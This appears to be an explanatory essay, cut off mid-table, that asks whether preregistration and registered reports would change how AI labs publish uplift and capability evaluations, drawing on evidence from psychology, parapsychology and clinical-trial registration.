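# Would preregistration and registered reports change how AI labs publish uplift and capability evaluations?

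## What do preregistration and registered reports require, and what do AI labs publish?

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a time-stamped document before the researchers know the results. A registered report is a journal article for which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Medical researchers adopted registration, and psychologists later adopted both practices, because they had come to distrust their fields' published research, where studies with striking results were far easier to find than studies without them.

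AI labs, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, may face a version of this problem. They test their own models, partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and publish the results themselves. Whether preregistration or registered reports would change what labs publish depends on which distortions each practice prevents and on who decides what goes into a lab's report.

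### How a published record goes wrong

A researcher with a finished data set still has many defensible choices to make, such as which participants to exclude or which measure to treat as the main one. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. A researcher who keeps trying analyses until one is statistically significant is p-hacking. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. That 5% applies to a single test, but across 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

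HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come before them. This is a problem because the same data cannot both suggest a hypothesis and test it. Selective outcome reporting means measuring several outcomes, then omitting or replacing some because of their results.

Publication bias acts on whole studies. A study is more likely to be published if it has the preferred kind of result, which in most sciences means a positive one that supports the hypothesis. In *A vaccine against bias*, Chris Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, recounts that the journal *Neuropsychologia* rejected a paper of his in September 2012 because one analysis, which he had openly reported, was non-significant, although it did not matter for the conclusions. Authors who learn from such rejections stop submitting such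 work or stop reporting such analyses.

Editors prefer positive results, but an organisation that publishes tests of its own product may want favourable ones, meaning results that serve its interests, whether positive or null.

### Preregistration

The Center for Open Science, in *Choosing the Right Preregistration Template*, defines preregistration as posting a time-stamped, read-only study plan to a public repository before data collection or analysis begins. The Center runs one such repository, the Open Science Framework (OSF). In the short *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, researchers state whether they have already collected data, their hypothesis, how they will measure the key outcome, the conditions they will assign people to, exactly which analyses they will run, their rule for excluding observations, and how they will determine the sample size. A copy of the longer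 OSF form at the University of Hamburg has a field for the direction of each hypothesis. In another field, researchers using existing data explain how they have kept themselves unaware of patterns in it.

A plan does not have to fix every step. Researchers can register rules of the form "if the data look like this, we will use that test". They can also register a plan to look at the data early, which would otherwise invalidate the statistics. *AsPredicted* (Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2015), the post that introduced their website of the same name, gives the example of collecting up to 60 observations per condition in batches of 20 and stopping early if p falls below 0.022.

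The best-known registry in medicine is ClinicalTrials.gov. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026), sponsors or investigators enter the eligibility criteria, interventions, design, and primary and secondary outcomes at registration. When the trial ends, they add the number of participants who went through each stage, their baseline characteristics, the outcome data and the adverse events to the same record. An OSF or AsPredicted plan has no such results section. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals consider a trial only if investigators registered it at or before the first patient's consent. ICMJE's policy, *Clinical Trials*, lists preventing selective publication and selective outcome reporting among the purposes of registration, and states that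 retrospective registration achieves none of those purposes.

The registries also differ in who can see a plan, which matters because readers can't use a hidden plan to discover that a study was never reported. According to the Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, OSF allows an embargo of up to four years, after which the plan becomes public, and withdrawing a plan leaves a public notice. On AsPredicted, a plan stays private unless an author releases it.

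Studies rarely go exactly to plan. Researchers who have not yet begun collecting data can register a new version on OSF and withdraw the old one. Those who have begun can keep a running "Transparent Changes" document and refer to it when they report their results; the Center for Open Science tells them that a preregistration is "a plan, not a prison". Willroth and Atherton (2024) propose a more uniform record, a table that lists each deviation with its type and reason, plus a section for decisions the plan never covered. They cite an earlier check of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, which found at least one deviation in 93% of them. Of the studies that deviated, 36% disclosed none of their deviations. Yet disclosing deviations seems to carry little risk for authors. Willroth and Atherton surveyed a small sample of journal editors, 34 of the 170 they approached,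 about how deviations affect their view of a paper. On a scale where 1 is strongly negative and 3 is neutral, the editors rated the effect of a disclosed deviation at 3.3 and that of an undisclosed one at 1.3.

Some deviations from a plan improve a study. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) lists missing information and the failure of an untested assumption among the reasons to deviate, and suggests judging each deviation by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. Readers can make that judgment only if researchers disclose the deviation.

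### Registered reports

A registered report goes through peer review in two stages. At Stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, their methods and analysis plan, and any pilot data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters, whether the hypotheses make sense, whether the methods could answer the question, and whether the plan is detailed enough to prevent undisclosed flexibility. At *Cortex*, the journal where Chambers introduced the format, the sample must be large enough to give every test a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Authors also name quality checks that are independent of the hypothesis, such as confirming that the drink made people drunk in a study of alcohol and cognition.

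If the plan passes, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, which means the journal will publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors collect their data only after this acceptance, and typically after depositing the approved protocol in a repository.

At Stage 2, authors submit the same introduction and methods, plus results and a discussion. They must report every planned analysis and may add unplanned ones under a separate label. Reviewers check that the study passed its quality checks, that the authors followed the protocol and that the data support the conclusions. Reviewers may not reopen the theory or the methods. According to *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022), an editor may not reject the paper over its results or a new concern about its method. An editor can still reject it for a failed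 quality check or a broken protocol, though at the three journals where Chambers handled registered reports, no paper had been rejected for either reason at the time of writing. The process also adds delay. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* puts the average wait for a final Stage 1 decision at about nine weeks, not counting the time authors spend on revisions.

In 1976 the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published experiments on supposed psychic abilities, adopted an early form of registered reports. It accepted or rejected some papers before data collection, and published them alongside ordinary papers for about 17 years. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that 8.4% of the hypothesis tests in the pre-accepted papers were significant, against 28.4% in the rest. Authors chose their own route, and the journal apparently kept none of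 the original plans, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Mainstream psychology took no notice of the policy. *Cortex* approved the modern format in November 2012, two months after Chambers's rejection from *Neuropsychologia*, and launched it in May 2013. More than 300 journals now offer it.

The table sets the two practices against the four distortions.

| Distortion | Preregistration | Registered report |
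|---|---|---|
| p-hacking | Limits it, if the plan is specific and someone compares it with the paper | Blocks it: reviewers look for loopholes in the plan, then check the paper against it |
| HARKing | Exposes it, because the original hypothesis carries a date | Blocks it: the hypotheses at Stage 2 must match those at Stage 1 |
| Selective outcome reporting | Exposes it, if readers can see the plan | Blocks it: authors must report every planned analysis |
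| Publication bias | Does not block it; a public plan at most reveals that a study existed | Blocks it at the journal: acceptance comes before the results |

"Blocks" describes how the design is meant to work, and practice can fall short of it. Authors can withdraw a study even after in-principle acceptance, which is one reason some modern systems log withdrawn studies. Still, the bottom row shows the main difference, which is that only the registered report separates the decision to publish from the result. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, judge the evidence for preregistration alone to be mixed and the evidence for registered reports to be much clearer. They cite a comparison in psychology where 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of standard articles.

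At least 13 journals have offered results-blind review, in which reviewers assess a finished study without seeing its findings. This addresses the journal's bias but leaves researchers free to p-hack. Review can also take place outside a journal. Chambers and Tzavella describe Peer Community in Registered Reports, whose reviewers assess plans and finished papers independently of journals. Researchers can then take a recommended paper to any participating journal.

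### What an AI lab publishes

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a long model report, also called a system card or model card. The report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model that Anthropic released in two forms with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's general abilities, tests of its safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, a broad assessment of whether the model behaves as intended, and evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

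A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Most are benchmarks, in which evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers. The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that the evaluators use to draw out the model's best performance. A low score may reflect a weak model or poor elicitation. Choosing an elicitation method is roughly like choosing an analysis in a psychology experiment, because reasonable people could choose differently and get a different result.

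An uplift study tests whether access to a model helps people perform a task. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, often assigning them at random, and compare how well each group does. The design is close to a clinical trial, with the model in place of the drug, and it gives researchers the same degrees of freedom over exclusions, outcomes and sample size. However, the registration rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) does not cover uplift studies, because the ICMJE defines a clinical trial by its health-related intervention and health outcome.

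Labs run these tests partly to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level, and significantly strengthened its protections as a result, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Staff do not always need proof that a model has the ability. In another announcement, OpenAI reported only that it could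 not "rule out" Critical capabilities. A test result near a threshold therefore directly affects how a company releases its product.

The company also decides what readers learn about that result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, note that many model reports look like scientific preprints but omit basic details of method. Some omissions are deliberate and sensible, because a full account of a weapons-related test could help someone develop a weapon. In those cases, they recommend that the lab show the details to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

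STREAM also includes a little preregistration. Under its 28 criteria, a lab should state, among other things, which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, whether it chose those scores before or after running the test, what evidence would falsify its conclusions, and whether it preregistered those conditions. But STREAM covers only reporting, so a lab that says it chose the scores after the test still meets the requirement to disclose the timing.

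Labs can also revise their reports after publication. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card's change log that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The company dated and disclosed the change, much as a careful psychologist would disclose a deviation from a preregistered plan. But without a registered plan, readers cannot tell which tests the company first meant to run, or whether it ran others that it did not report.

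A psychologist needs an editor's consent to publish in a journal, and in-principle acceptance commits the editor before the results are known. An AI lab designs, runs and interprets its own evaluations, then posts the report on its own website. The law may require some disclosure, but no editor decides whether the results are published. This removes the publication bias caused by editors rejecting null results, but nobody is there to object if the lab withholds results it would rather not publish. A lab could start preregistering its evaluations now, without anyone else's approval. In-principle acceptance is harder to copy because the lab would be promising only itself that it would publish, and it is the one party with a reason to break that promise.

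## Do registered reports and preregistration reduce positive results in psychology?

Psychologists have used both practices for more than a decade, so other researchers have been able to count the positive results. Registered reports contain far fewer of them than ordinary articles. Studies that were only preregistered contain somewhat fewer or no fewer, depending on who counted and how.

### Is 96% too many?

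Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports in psychology they had found by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. They coded only the first hypothesis in each article and counted it as positive if the article reported full or partial support. Results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Pick and colleagues cite this comparison.

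A figure of 96% would be suspicious even with nothing to compare it to. The share of positive results a field should expect depends on how many of its hypotheses are true, on the power of its studies (the chance that a study detects an effect that exists), and on alpha (the false positive rate, conventionally 5%):

expected positive share = (share of true hypotheses × power) + (share of false hypotheses × alpha)

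If half of the hypotheses are true and studies have 80% power, the expected share of positive results is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.05), or 42.5%. To reach 96%, studies would need at least 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. With perfect power, about 95.8% of the hypotheses would have to be true. That is hard to believe, because only about half of psychology findings replicate in large replication projects (Haeffel, 2022, *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*).

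Publication bias could produce the 96% without anyone analysing their data badly. Suppose 42.5% of studies come out positive and journals publish all of those. The published share reaches 96% if journals also publish about one in 32 of the negative studies. P-hacking would let journals be less selective. If flexible analysis raised the real false positive rate from 5% to 30%, 55% of studies would come out positive, and journals could publish one in 20 of the negative studies and still reach 96%. HARKing could also raise the share, since it always yields a supported hypothesis. Many mixtures of the three would give the same number. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, warns that the gap between 96% and 44% does not show which mechanism is responsible.

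The formula also shows that a researcher who wanted a null result could easily get one by recruiting too few people. With 20% power and half of the hypotheses true, only 12.5% of studies come out positive.

### Do researchers save their doubtful hypotheses for registered reports?

Researchers weren't randomly assigned to write registered reports, so the 44% figure may also reflect hypotheses that were less likely to be true in the first place.

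One reason to suspect this is that many registered reports are replications, which repeat an earlier study to see whether its result holds. According to O'Mahony's (2023) Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, replications made up 58% of the registered reports in Scheel's sample and under 3% of the ordinary articles. Without the replications, the positive share among registered reports rises from 44% to 50%. Those percentages imply that 15 of the 30 original studies and 16 of the 41 replications (39%) were positive. The replications therefore lower the positive share, but even without them it is far below the 96% for ordinary articles.

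Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and colleagues retested 274 positive claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences, using large samples and plans that reviewers had examined in advance. They found the original pattern again for 151 claims (55%). The lower rate in Scheel's sample, 39%, would fit with authors picking findings they already distrusted, but that sample had only 41 replications, so chance could account for much of the difference.

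Authors may also choose registered reports for original ideas they have doubts about. In-principle acceptance protects them if the prediction fails, so the format suits risky hypotheses, as Chambers and Tzavella have suggested. This probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because it mostly affects the 44% rate in registered reports. Even if psychologists sent every doubtful hypothesis to registered reports, ordinary articles could honestly reach 96% only if almost all the remaining hypotheses were true and the studies had almost perfect power.

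To make the comparison fairer, O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, as close as possible in topic, design and population. The articles came from the same journal because journals that offer registered reports may be stricter about everything they publish. O'Mahony also coded every hypothesis, since researchers might list the ones that worked first in ordinary articles. Excluding articles with no identifiable hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report had at least partial support, compared with 78% in an ordinary article (the medians were 50% and 100%). Counting only full support, the averages were 35% and 62%.

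The gap here is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in Scheel and colleagues' study. Better matching may have narrowed it, but so may including all hypotheses instead of only the first.

Small samples don't seem to explain the extra null results in registered reports. The median sample before exclusions was about 147 in the registered reports and 91 in the ordinary articles. Failed experiments might explain some of the null results. Some articles included a manipulation check, a test of whether the experimenters had changed what they meant to change. Among articles with such checks, an average of 77% of the checks passed in registered reports, compared with 95% in ordinary articles. The registered experiments may have been less reliable, or researchers may leave failed checks out of ordinary articles.

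O'Mahony's coders knew which kind of article they were reading, and O'Mahony did not preregister the analysis. Still, two different methods show a large gap, and the formula gives an independent reason to distrust the ordinary articles. Registered reports very probably reduce the share of positive results in print. It is unknown how much of the reduction is due to the format and how much to the hypotheses that authors choose to test this way.

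### Preregistration without a promise to publish

The evidence for preregistration on its own is weaker, and some of the figures cited for it come from samples that include registered reports. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared 900 effects drawn at random from psychology articles without preregistration with 93 effects from preregistered ones. The median effect, expressed as a correlation (r) from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) puts the share of positive results at 79% without preregistration and 64% with it.

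If the smaller effects are nearer the truth, researchers who plan around the larger ones will recruit too few participants. A researcher who expected an r of 0.36 would need about 58 participants for 80% power. If the true value were 0.16, a study of that size would detect it only about 22% of the time, and the researcher would have needed about 300 participants. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preregistration, because Schäfer and Schwarz's preregistered group included registered reports and most of the preregistered studies were replications. Another comparison that Wiseman and Watt summarise, with 48% positive results against 66%, also mixed preregistration with registered reports.

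Wiseman and Watt identify only one earlier comparison in psychology that excluded registered reports. In that comparison, researchers paired each of 193 studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with a study on a similar topic from the same year that was not preregistered. The results supported two of the five predictions the researchers had preregistered.

| Prediction about preregistered studies | Preregistered | Not preregistered | Supported? |
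|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive results | 69% | 68% | No |
| Smaller effects (mean r) | 0.29 | 0.36 | No; the difference was not significant |
| Fewer p-values wrong enough to change a conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% | No; the difference was not significant |
| More use of power analysis to set the sample size | 55% | 23% | Yes |
| Larger samples (median) | 216 | 116 | Yes |

Advocates sometimes cite this comparison in support of preregistration. It supports the view that people who preregister plan more carefully and recruit more participants, but not that they report fewer positive results. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 99% confidence interval of about 55% to 79% for the share of positive results in preregistered studies. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. They looked up the result for each registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies,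 but in the others they counted every result that was not a check or labelled exploratory. This probably brought in minor results and lowered the positive share for studies that weren't preregistered.

Equal shares of positive results can also hide a real improvement. Suppose again that half of all hypotheses are true. Ordinary studies with 50% power and a false positive rate raised to 25% by p-hacking would come out positive 37.5% of the time, and so would preregistered studies with 70% power and a 5% false positive rate. But a third of the ordinary studies' positive results would be false, compared with about 7% of the preregistered studies'. The researchers found no difference when they adjusted for sample size, which counts against this explanation, though they describe the check as crude.

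Economists have found something similar. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which produces too many results just past the threshold for significance. In the working-paper version, they report no meaningful difference between preregistered trials and the rest. They did find significantly less p-hacking in preregistered trials that had a complete pre-analysis plan, a document that sets out the statistical tests in advance. Many preregistrations had no such plan, or one with too little detail to constrain the researchers, which likely explains the lack of an overall difference.

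Two recent comparisons from other fields found fewer positive results in preregistered studies. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Among articles with a hypothesis, 45.5% of the preregistered ones reported full support for it, against 56.7% of the others. Bennett and colleagues call the effect negligible, which seems to understate it slightly, because the gap was larger for studies that found no support at all (28% of preregistered studies, against 15% of the others). *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed research linking brain measures to psychological traits and found at least one significant association in 81% of preregistered studies, against 97% of the rest. Sample sizes were about the same in both groups, but only 26 of the 515 studies were preregistered, so the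 81% represents just 21 studies.

The third comparison, which uses a parapsychology registry, shows a much larger difference. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has registered studies of supposed psychic abilities since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a hypothesis-testing study, ask for changes to almost all of them, and then post the plans publicly. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing starts. No journal promises to publish the results. Wiseman and Watt found support for 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered studies from the same journals.

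Parapsychology is useful here because, if psychic abilities do not exist, the share of true hypotheses is zero and the formula predicts about 5% positive results. The unregistered studies had roughly nine times that share and the registered ones about three times. So careful registration seems to have removed much but not all of the excess. Wiseman and Watt mention flaws that a plan would not fix, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up ordinary sensory cues. Missing results could matter too, since researchers had posted results for only 38 of the 53 hypothesis-testing studies. Watt also helped found the registry, and the two authors did the coding themselves.

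Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries work only when someone scrutinises the plans and everyone can see them. Evidence from one small field can't establish that, but it fits what Brodeur and colleagues found in economics. If they are right, an AI lab that posted a brief, unreviewed plan for an evaluation would be using the form of preregistration with the least evidence that it works.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

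Papers often depart from their preregistrations, and not only in the *Psychological Science* check that Willroth and Atherton cite. Bennett and colleagues looked at 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis and found that 93 (69%) had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. Vague preregistrations make such mismatches hard to detect. O'Mahony cites an attempt to count the hypotheses in a set of preregistrations in which the coders' agreement was as low as 14%.

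O'Mahony also compared 12 registered reports with 12 ordinary articles that had preregistered plans on the Open Science Framework. Coders checked each finished article against its plan and treated it as evidence of HARKing if a hypothesis had been added, dropped or changed in meaning. They found no such evidence in the registered reports and some in the preregistered articles. The sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising, since reviewers check a registered report against its plan.

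Even experts can misdescribe their own preregistration. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues, who included prominent advocates of preregistration, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new psychological findings replicated at a high rate when labs used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The team had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but their plan did not cover the analyses behind the headline claim. The peer reviewers missed this, but critics found it by checking the project's records, the kind of check a dated plan allows.

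*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that preregistration does not help readers judge how severely a study tested its hypothesis if researchers may depart from the plan. Lakens's advice to judge each deviation by its effect on the test answers this objection, but only for deviations that researchers disclose. To find the others, someone has to compare the plan with the paper, and outside registered reports usually nobody is responsible for doing so.

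### Are the studies any better?

Careless work is unlikely to explain the null results in registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, an article on preclinical neuroscience, describes a study in which Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. The researchers rated the registered reports much higher on overall quality and on the rigour of their methods and analysis. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and they did not rate ordinary papers higher on any of the criteria. Conscientious researchers may be more drawn to the format, so this too is a correlation.

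A more basic objection is that these reforms don't fix weak theory. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued that a good theory already dictates which comparisons a researcher should make, leaving little room for p-hacking. Writing down a vague theory's predictions early does not improve the theory. Haeffel is more sympathetic to the reforms but thinks they don't address psychology's main problem, and cites a review in which only 15% of articles in *Psychological Science* explicitly tested predictions derived from a theory. O'Mahony's thesis offers some support for this. On average, 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were stated clearly, compared with 68% in an ordinary article, so reviewing the plans in advance had apparently not made the hypotheses clearer.

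Defenders of preregistration reply that it is meant to let others see how hard a test a prediction has faced, not to improve theories. They add that the critics have not produced an example of a theory precise enough to settle every exclusion rule and statistical model in advance. Both replies seem right, and they are compatible with Haeffel's objection. Haeffel sees registered reports as a partial remedy, because researchers who can publish a failed prediction have less reason to avoid risky ones. The objection also matters less for an uplift study, which can test whether a model helps without a theory of why it does.

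Other critics worry that fixing a plan discourages researchers from exploring their data, but O'Mahony found exploratory analyses in 75% of registered reports and 57% of ordinary articles. Researchers may not explore more when they write registered reports. They have to label unplanned analyses in those reports, while in ordinary articles they can present them as planned.

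## What changed when clinical trials had to be registered?

Medicine is a closer comparison for AI labs than psychology, because drug companies test their own products and profit when the results look good. It also offers better evidence, because US drug companies have to submit their trial results to a regulator. Researchers have therefore compared what the companies found with what journals published, before and after registration became compulsory.

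### Antidepressant trials before compulsory registration

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. The FDA approved these drugs between 1987 and 2004, and its reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or unclear. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that Turner and colleagues thought made them look positive, and only three were reported as negative or unclear.

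A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. Unpublished trials and misleading articles together produced this gap. Correcting the 11 misleading articles without publishing the missing trials would have lowered the published share of positive trials to 73%. Publishing every trial without correcting those articles would have lowered it to 66%.

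The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. The average difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations, was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures, so a little over half of the inflation came from missing trials and the rest from how the articles reported the published ones. In each of the 11 misleading articles, the primary outcome the company had named in advance was not statistically significant. Nine articles left it out, and two put it below a more favourable result.

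To work out what share of studies is missing from the journals, a researcher needs a list of all the studies, including the failures. The FDA had one because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use in support of an application, along with a protocol that fixes the methods of analysis. They later submit the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. Turner and colleagues looked only at drugs that won approval, so their list leaves out any trials companies may have run on drugs they abandoned.

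So the companies had, in effect, preregistered all 74 trials. The FDA was hard to mislead because its staff had the plans and compared them with the results. Journal readers didn't have this protection, because they could not easily see the plans. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team relied on copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

The FDA's files do not show who was to blame for the unpublished trials. Companies may not have submitted them to journals, or editors may have rejected them. But authors, not editors, wrote the 11 misleading articles.

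### How registration became compulsory

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the ICMJE, the committee of medical journal editors, announced that its members would require registration before the first patient enrolled, and the rule took effect in 2005. Registrations rose by 73% over five months that year, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

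The editors' rule requires a company to register a trial by the time it enrols its first patient, before it knows how the trial will turn out. The company therefore has to register any trial it might later want to publish, and the public entry remains if the trial fails. But editors have no power over a company that registers a trial and never submits an article about it.

Congress addressed that problem in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of US academic organisations, summarises the Act's requirements. Sponsors must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and post its results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The duty to post results resembles the promise of publication in a registered report, but it is imposed by law, and the results appear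 in the registry whether or not a journal accepts them.

At first, the duty to post results applied only to FDA-approved products, so a company could abandon a drug without posting its trial results. The Final Rule, a regulation in effect since January 2017, extended the duty to unapproved products. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but most still fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law does not cover phase 1 drug trials (the earliest tests in people), observational studies or studies of behavioural treatments.

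### Did more negative trials reach print?

In their follow-up, Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, as before, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) were published as negative. For the older drugs, that figure was 11% (four of 37) according to the follow-up, or 8% (three of 36) by the counts in the 2008 paper, so the improvement is large either way. The published results overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half the earlier 0.10.

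Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The remaining two appeared only in an article that pooled them and reported a significant benefit. Pooling alone would not have made the result significant, but the article also handled dropouts with a method other than the primary one.

One table in the follow-up supports registration more directly than the overall trend. It lists a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published in some form, but six of the eight trials without a number were not. Among negative trials, six of the eight with a number were published as negative, compared with one of the seven without. However, five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, and the unregistered trials may have been older, so the difference could reflect the practices of one company or one period.

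Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they say much of it might have happened anyway. Companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants, and a public scorecard had begun to rate them on transparency.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neurological and psychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 law. Sponsors registered 64% of the earlier trials and posted results for 10%, but did both for all of the later trials. Of the 29 earlier trials that were not positive, ten went unpublished and seven were published with misleading interpretations. All six such trials after the law were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

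Six is a small number, and a small share of the 41 later trials given that half of Turner's were negative. Selection may explain the small share. Turner and colleagues point out that some before-and-after comparisons include only "pivotal" trials, a label that trials often receive after they have succeeded.

### Why did large heart trials stop showing benefits?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reported a much larger change. They examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

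Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier investigators measured many outcomes and emphasized whichever came out best. Seven of the 30 earlier articles named no primary outcome, while all of the later articles named one. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the later trials could have been reported as positive, which is close to the earlier rate.

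Kaplan and Irvin also considered rival explanations. They doubted that later trials had switched to comparing new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after). They doubted that journals had changed which trials they published, because nearly all NHLBI trials of this size reach print. They also doubted that drug companies were running out of good ideas, because the FDA had already approved the treatments in these trials. They were less able to dismiss improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running trials.

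Differences in what the trials measured may explain some of the decline, but not most of it. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Such measures are usually easier to change than rates of death or heart attack. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or another clinical event, seven of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

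The trials' start dates are a bigger problem for the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 "registered" trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, two of them in 1991, so their investigators can't have registered them there in advance. Registering partway through could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes once they saw the results. But only one of those 18 trials showed a benefit, so whatever made positive results rarer may predate the registry.

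No earlier trial was registered and every later one was, so the data also can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the link causal and that their findings may not apply to industry-sponsored trials. Their strongest evidence is the 12 trials with a benefit on a secondary measure. They show how much outcome switching could have achieved, but not how often earlier investigators switched outcomes.

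### Outcome switching after registration

For six weeks in late 2015, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial report in five leading medical journals against the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial report disclosed the change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial.

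The 87% figure makes the problem sound worse than it was, since omitting one minor outcome was enough to count. Thirteen trials (19%) failed to report a planned primary outcome anywhere. COMPare's counts also don't show whether the changes made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies that compared trial plans with published articles. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined the effect on statistical significance and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

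The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
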